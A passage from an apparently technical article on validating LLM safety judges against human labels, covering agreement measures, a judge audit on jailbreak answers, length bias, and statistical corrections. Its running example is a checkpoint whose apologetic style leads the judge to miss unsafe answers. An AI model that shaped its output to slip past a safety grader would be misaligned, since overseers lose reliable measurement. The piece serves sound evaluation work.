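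Many of the reported differences are small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's rate of harmless responses to single requests was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. Such rates are sensitive to the judge's false positives. If two models each respond unsafely to 2% of requests and the judge catches 90% of those responses, a false positive rate of 1% for one model and 2% for the other would produce measured unsafe rates of 2.8% and 3.8%.

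A judge that disliked Opus 5.5's general style would probably mark it down on most topics, but the card reports a decline concentrated in one. In longer conversations, the card reports an improvement on biological weapons and declines on surveillance and influence operations. This pattern looks more like changed conduct than a general reaction to style by the judge, although a model's style can also vary by topic.

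OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. A judge that tended to rate responses as safe could produce the first result but not, by itself, the second. A judge that failed to detect newer kinds of refusal could produce the second by undercounting unnecessary refusals.

Neither OpenAI's statement nor the summary of the Opus 5.5 results names the model that graded the answers or gives its error rates. To interpret the comparisons, readers need to know which judge scored each model, whether its prompt stayed the same, and how often it misgraded each model's answers. Anthropic's study of political even-handedness did at least name its graders and report where they disagreed.

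The test also has to stay the same. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations after releasing Astra, and in September 2026 it added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix of the system card. Those results are the right baseline for a later model tested on the new versions, because comparing it with Astra's original scores would confuse the effect of changing the test with the effect of changing the model.

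## Checking judges against human labels and correcting their scores

A developer can only learn how often a judge misgrades each checkpoint by having people label some of the answers it graded. The developer can also use those labels to correct the judge's scores. But a developer who labels the wrong answers, or reduces the labels to a single agreement figure, can still miss errors that make an unchanged model look safer.

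### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's label matches the human label. The judge in the first worked example flagged 70 of 100 unsafe answers and 90 of 900 acceptable ones, so its labels matched the human labels on 880 of the 1,000 answers, or 88%. A judge that passed every answer would match on 900, or 90%, while missing all 100 unsafe answers.

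Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the people would agree if each labelled answers at random but kept their own overall rate of "unsafe" labels. Here people label 10% of answers unsafe and the judge flags 16%. By chance they would both choose "unsafe" on 1.6% of answers and both choose "safe" on 75.6%, a total of 77.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772) = 0.47, and the judge that passes everything gets 0.

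Kappa still depends on how common unsafe answers are. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, this judge's kappa would be 0.60 if half the answers were unsafe and 0.10 if 1% were. So if a new checkpoint is much safer than the old one, kappa can fall without the judge getting worse. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the sensitivity and the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes. For this judge, that average is 80% regardless of how many answers are unsafe.

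Any of these measures can hide an artifact if the developer calculates it on all the labelled answers together. Take again the two checkpoints that are both unsafe on 20% of prompts but score 22% and 18%, because the second has learned to apologise and the judge misses more of its unsafe answers:

| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
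| Flagged by the judge | 22% | 18% | 20% |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

On the combined answers, the judge agrees with people 92% of the time and flags exactly as many answers as they do. Its errors on the two checkpoints go in opposite directions, so they cancel in the combined count but add up when the checkpoints are compared. A developer who saw only the last column would conclude that the judge is accurate and has no overall bias, and would miss the error in the comparison.

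A judge can also agree closely with human labels while relying on an artifact that rarely appears on its own. For example, if nearly every apology in the labelled answers is part of a refusal, high agreement doesn't show whether the judge is responding to the refusal or to the apology.

### An audit of four safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a different paper from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, is the largest recent audit of safety judges. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both plainly and under several kinds of attack, and collected 6,642 human labels for the answers. Raters scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

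The main comparison used data in which half the answers were harmful, so a judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time. Overall accuracy was between 51% and 59% for three of the four judges. Accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answers. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

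These figures cover only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged, so they don't mean that the judges do no better than chance on ordinary data. The researchers ran this fifth judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, on every answer before any labelling. Most of the answers it didn't flag were obvious refusals, and labelling those would have used up the budget. Raters considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (about 22%) harmful.

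One judge had therefore already misjudged every harmless answer in the sample, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 50 of 1,000 acceptable answers, and 30 of those answers are the same. An audit that labels only the answers the first judge flags would put the second judge's false positive rate at 60% (30 of 50), when it is really 5% (50 of 1,000). The actual audit's data suggest a large overlap, since three of the judges were right on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges had misjudged.

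The audit can't show the judges' sensitivity on ordinary data either. No rater saw any harmful answers that StrongREJECT passed, so nobody knows how many there were or whether the other judges would have caught them.

This gap also affects the researchers' recommended correction, which multiplies the flagged share by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful). This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. Applied to the two checkpoints above, it turns 22% into 18% and 18% into 14%. Both corrected figures are too low, and the false 4-point improvement remains.

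The differences between models are more informative than the overall accuracy, because the same filter applied to every model. But some of these differences may come from where the raters set the threshold for harm. They gave a 3, which counted as harmful, to an answer that provided some relevant information with significant caveats, and a 2, which did not, to one that seemed to engage but subtly redirected the user. A judge with a slightly different threshold would disagree with the raters mostly on hedged answers, and some models hedge more than others.

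The researchers also offer a benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Average accuracy on these requests was 70%, up from the mid-50s on the full set. Some of that gain is automatic, because they chose the requests by the judges' accuracy on the same data. A developer who used only these requests would also stop testing the harms that judges are worst at recognising.

### Length preferences of judges and people

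Human labels can also show how much of a judge's preference for long answers people share. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had people compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, then gave the same pairs to twelve judges. The table shows how often each group chose the longer answer, with ties counting half:

| Criterion | Judges chose longer | People chose longer | Ties among human labels |
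|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 66.8% | 65.4% | 42.7% |
| Naturalness | 65.9% | 59.4% | 38.4% |
| Truthfulness | 63.4% | 57.2% | 72.4% |
| Safety | 57.2% | 51.0% | 94.6% |
| Overall quality | 71.0% | 67.8% | 13.8% |

Averaged over the criteria, judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. Counting all of the judges' preference as bias would therefore overstate their bias, because people mostly share that preference. The gap between judges and people is wider for safety and truthfulness, at 6.2 points each, than for overall quality.

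On safety, people called nearly every pair a tie, so most of the gap must come from judges that picked a winner where people saw no difference. When a judge did this, it picked the longer answer 68.5% of the time. A developer might reduce the problem by making it easier for the judge to call a tie. The choice of judge also matters, since the safety gap was 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 for GPT-5, but 15.6 for Qwen2.5-72B.

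Nobody rewrote the answers, so the extra preference doesn't prove that length itself swayed the judges. For overall quality, the gap disappeared when the two answers' lengths differed by less than 25% and rose to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. A length bias would produce this pattern, but very long answers also tend to differ more in content. The guidelines also excluded refusals, so the safety figures cover ordinary answers and provide little evidence of how judges compare a short refusal with long compliance.

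The five best judges agreed with one another more (κ = 0.46) than with people (κ = 0.28). Only one person labelled each pair before someone else reviewed it, so the study didn't measure how well people agree with one another. The judges' agreement with people might therefore be closer to the level of agreement between people than 0.28 suggests.

A developer who can't afford many labels may read the judge's explanations instead. Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal mistakes by giving people only the text of 390 explanations and asking which answer each one favoured. The explanations nearly always supported the judge's verdict, whether or not it was correct. When the verdict was wrong, readers said the explanation favoured the judge's answer in 87% of cases and the correct answer in 2%.

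### Raters' own biases and disagreements

All of these comparisons treat human labels as the truth, but raters have biases too. In the PRIMEAPE data, people chose the longer answer 77.0% of the time in Hindi and 52.7% of the time in Norwegian. They rated 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French pairs as ties on naturalness. The answers differed between languages, but a gap that large probably also reflects how a few raters in each language understood the question. Excluding ties, raters preferred the answer labelled A in 58% to 64% of comparisons on every criterion except safety, which indicates a position bias if the answers were in random order.

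Correcting a judge's scores against human labels can't remove a bias that the human raters share. Suppose apologies also mislead people, though less than they mislead the judge, and raters label one in ten of the second checkpoint's unsafe answers as safe. They would find 18% of its answers unsafe, and a perfect correction of the judge would also give 18% instead of the true 20%. More labels would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

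With human labels for the original answers alone, a developer can't tell a real difference in safety from the raters' reaction to style. The developer can test for that reaction by having one group of raters label the original answers and another group label restyled versions. EMBER did something similar with hedges and found almost no effect on its nine readers.

Raters can also disagree because an answer is borderline. If six of ten people call an answer unsafe, a majority vote records it as unsafe. A judge that always flags it then scores 100%, while one that flags it 60% of the time scores 60%, even though the second judge matches the raters' opinions better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) instead compares the distribution of the judge's ratings with that of the human ratings. For this, a developer needs to collect several labels for at least some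 of the answers and keep them all, not just the majority vote.

### Correcting with error rates

The first way to correct a judge's score is to work backwards from its error rates. If *m* is the measured unsafe rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

true rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests that sometimes misdiagnose people. Lee and colleagues proposed it for language-model judges, estimating *s* and *f* from answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Any confidence interval has to allow for chance variation in both that labelled sample and the answers that only the judge scored.

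In the apology example, the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers from both checkpoints but catches 90% of the first checkpoint's unsafe answers and 70% of the second's. Using each checkpoint's own rates gives

- first checkpoint: (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20%;
- second checkpoint: (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 20%.

The false improvement disappears, but a developer who had labelled only the first checkpoint's answers might use the judge's error rates on those answers to correct both scores. The second checkpoint's corrected score would then be (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 15.3%. The apparent improvement would grow from 4 points to 4.7, and the correction would make it look more trustworthy.

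Fiedler shows how much worse this can get with a weak judge. The academic questions on which he compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 have known answers, so he could check each estimate against the truth. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, as estimated with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
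|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error rates shared by both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

With shared error rates, the correction moved both estimates further from the truth. In biology it put Gemma 33 points behind although it was ahead, and the interval excluded zero by a wide margin. This happened because the correction divides by *s* − *f* (Youden's J), and when J is close to zero, a small mismatch in error rates causes a huge error in the estimate. Separate error rates avoided the false conclusion that Gemma was behind in biology, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

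Fiedler recommends estimating J for each of the two models and checking whether the values differ. This check can miss a problem. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but using shared error rates still produced a clearly wrong result. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining error can make one look better.

Using the same error rates for different checkpoints is easier to defend if the developer groups answers by the feature that misleads the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and includes a version with separate groups, for judges that are more accurate on some answers than on others. If the judge's errors depended only on whether an answer apologises, a developer could measure *s* and *f* once for apologetic answers and once for the rest, then apply them to any checkpoint.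 The developer would need labels from both checkpoints to confirm that nothing else affects the errors.

### Prediction-powered inference

The second correction, prediction-powered inference, doesn't divide by anything. It starts from the judge's average on all the answers and adds the average amount by which people differ from the judge on the labelled ones:

corrected rate = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled answers,

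where an unsafe label counts as 1 and a safe label as 0.

Suppose the judge scores 5,000 answers from each checkpoint, and people label another 300 from each, which the judge also scores. In the first checkpoint's 300, raters would on average find 6 unsafe answers that the judge missed and 12 safe ones that it flagged as unsafe. The correction is (6 − 12) / 300, or −2 percentage points, which lowers the judge's unsafe rate from 22% to 20%. In the second checkpoint's 300, they would on average find 18 missed answers and 12 false alarms, a correction of +2 points, which raises the rate from 18% to 20%.

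Those are averages, and a single sample of 300 will often be off by a few points. For each checkpoint, the variance of the corrected rate is

*m*(1 − *m*) / 5,000 + *v* / 300,

where *v* is the variance of the human-minus-judge differences, 0.0596 for the first checkpoint and 0.0996 for the second. Adding the two checkpoints' variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.4 points for the difference between them, and so a 95% interval of about 4.8 points either way. A corrected difference of zero would be compatible with no change, with a real 4-point improvement and with a 4-point decline.

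Without the correction, the developer would report a 4-point improvement with a margin of only 1.6 points. That margin is much narrower than the corrected one, but the 4-point estimate is wrong.

More labels narrow the interval, as this table for the same example shows. The last column is what the developer would get by ignoring the judge and comparing the human labels alone:

| Labels per checkpoint | Margin with the judge's scores | Margin with human labels only |
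|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 points | 11.1 points |
| 300 | 4.8 points | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 2.3 points | 2.5 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point change, the developer would need about 1,100 labels per checkpoint. Scoring more answers with the judge would hardly help, because 300 labels would leave a margin of error of 4.5 points even with an unlimited number of judged answers.

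With the same 300 labels, the first correction would give a margin of about 6.2 points, nearly as wide as the margin without a judge. The margin is this wide because the correction estimates sensitivity from only about 60 unsafe answers per checkpoint, then divides the resulting error by J.

Prediction-powered inference can reduce precision when unsafe answers are rare. If a checkpoint is unsafe on 2% of prompts, and a judge flags 90% of the unsafe answers and 2% of the safe ones, nearly all of the judge's disagreements with the human labels are false alarms. These add more noise than the judge's correct verdicts remove, so the corrected estimate would be slightly less precise than one from the human labels alone.

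A refined version called PPI++, which Fiedler used for the last row of his table, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

corrected rate = human mean on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's mean on all answers − judge's mean on the labelled answers).

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best weight in the 2% example is about 0.48. As a judge gets worse, the best weight approaches zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't cause the extreme errors that come from dividing by a small J. Even so, in Fiedler's biology comparison the estimate had the right direction but overstated the difference threefold, and its interval excluded the true value.

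### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their tests on real data, the savings were even smaller.

In safety scoring, a model's accuracy can be defined as the share of its answers that are acceptable, and a judge's accuracy as the share of its verdicts that are correct. If a checkpoint gives acceptable answers to 98% of prompts, the limit applies to any judge that is right on 98% of answers or fewer. Many safety comparisons between recent models will fall under this limit, because the models rarely fail and judges are seldom that accurate.

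The limit does not apply to the apology example, because the judge is right on at least 90% of answers and the checkpoints are safe on only 80%. Even so, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed only modestly. Matching a margin of 4.8 points with human labels alone would take about 540 labels per checkpoint, roughly 1.8 times the 300 used with the judge. The reduction is larger on the first checkpoint than on the second, where the judge makes more mistakes. A change of style that misleads the judge therefore also raises the number of labels a developer needs.

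In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to correct for judges' shared biases without human labels. They treat several judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared influences, such as a preference for long answers, and use the correlations among the judges to separate the two. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced the error of combined scores by up to 26.8%.

For scores on a continuous scale, the method assumes that quality is the shared influence that moves the judges' scores together most strongly. If an apology moved every judge's score more than a difference in safety did, the method would treat the apology as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers in cases where this assumption may fail, and a comparison between two checkpoints with different styles is likely to be one of them.

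### A regression that includes the grader

Developers often have more to account for than two checkpoints and one judge. At the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose putting human and automated graders into one regression with the models they grade. (The first author is not the Dubois who worked on AlpacaEval.) For yes/no safety labels, a simple version would be

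log-odds of "unsafe" = general level + grader + checkpoint + grader × checkpoint.

The log-odds of a rate *p* are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The grader term is how strict a grader is overall, and the checkpoint term is how much the checkpoints differ. The last term allows a grader to be stricter with one checkpoint than the other, which is differential judge error.

In the apology example, people label 20% of each checkpoint's answers unsafe, so the human labels show no difference between the checkpoints. The judge labels 22% of one checkpoint's answers unsafe and 18% of the other's, so its log-odds fall from −1.27 to −1.52. The grader × checkpoint term is therefore −0.25. Without that term, the regression would attribute part of the fall to a difference between the checkpoints.

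The framework also helps explain low agreement. In one simulated example, automated graders gave consistently lower scores than people, and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure for any number of graders, was below zero. Agreement rose considerably after the researchers adjusted for each grader's average strictness. Scores from such a judge would be a poor measure of how good a model is, but they could still compare two models fairly because the judge is equally strict with both. The judge in the apology example has high agreement but compares models unfairly.

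An extension for pairwise comparisons gives each grader its own length term, so a developer can see how much more a judge favours long answers than people do. AlpacaEval's length correction has no term for human graders and removes the whole effect of length on the judge's preferences, including any part that people share.

All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover biases the researchers built in, but not how large such biases are in real judges. The regression also doesn't reduce the need for human labels, since estimating the grader × checkpoint term requires human-labelled answers from both checkpoints.

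Dubois and colleagues at the Institute also describe a common rule that treats effects within 0.18 on the log-odds scale as too small to matter. This threshold is too loose for close comparisons. A shift of 0.18 raises a rate of 20% to 23%, and those 3 points are most of the 4-point difference in the example. A developer should set the threshold based on the size of the change they plan to report.

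### What to label

A developer should label a random sample of answers from every checkpoint in the comparison, including answers that the judge passed. Labels for the old checkpoint can't show whether the judge makes more mistakes on the new one, and neither can a mixed sample if the developer reports only the judge's overall agreement with the human labels. Using the same prompts for each checkpoint helps because pairing the answers removes some of the variation caused by differences in prompt difficulty.

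When unsafe answers are rare, most labels in a simple random sample go to safe answers. At a true rate of 2%, 300 answers would include about six unsafe ones. The developer can instead sample randomly from the answers the judge flagged and, separately, from those it passed, then weight each group by its real size. If the judge flagged 188 of 5,000 answers, people could label all 188 and a random 300 of the other 4,812. Each of those 300 would represent about 16 passed answers. This still leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many unsafe answers the judge missed. If raters found nothing unsafe among the 300, up to about 1% of the passed answers could still be unsafe, which is half the rate the developer is trying to measure.

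Raters shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote an answer or what the judge decided. The developer should shuffle the checkpoints' answers together and give every rater some from each, so that one strict rater doesn't make one checkpoint look worse. If the checkpoints' styles differ, raters may still guess which answers are newer. The developer can partly check for this by having other raters label restyled copies of some answers.

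The labels stay useful if the developer later replaces the judge, since the new judge can score the same labelled answers. A new checkpoint needs new labels, at least until the developer has shown that the judge's error rates stay the same across checkpoints. When publishing a comparison, the developer should give the sensitivity and false positive rate for each checkpoint, with intervals and the number of labels used. Fiedler adds that if these figures are poor, the developer should weaken the claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.
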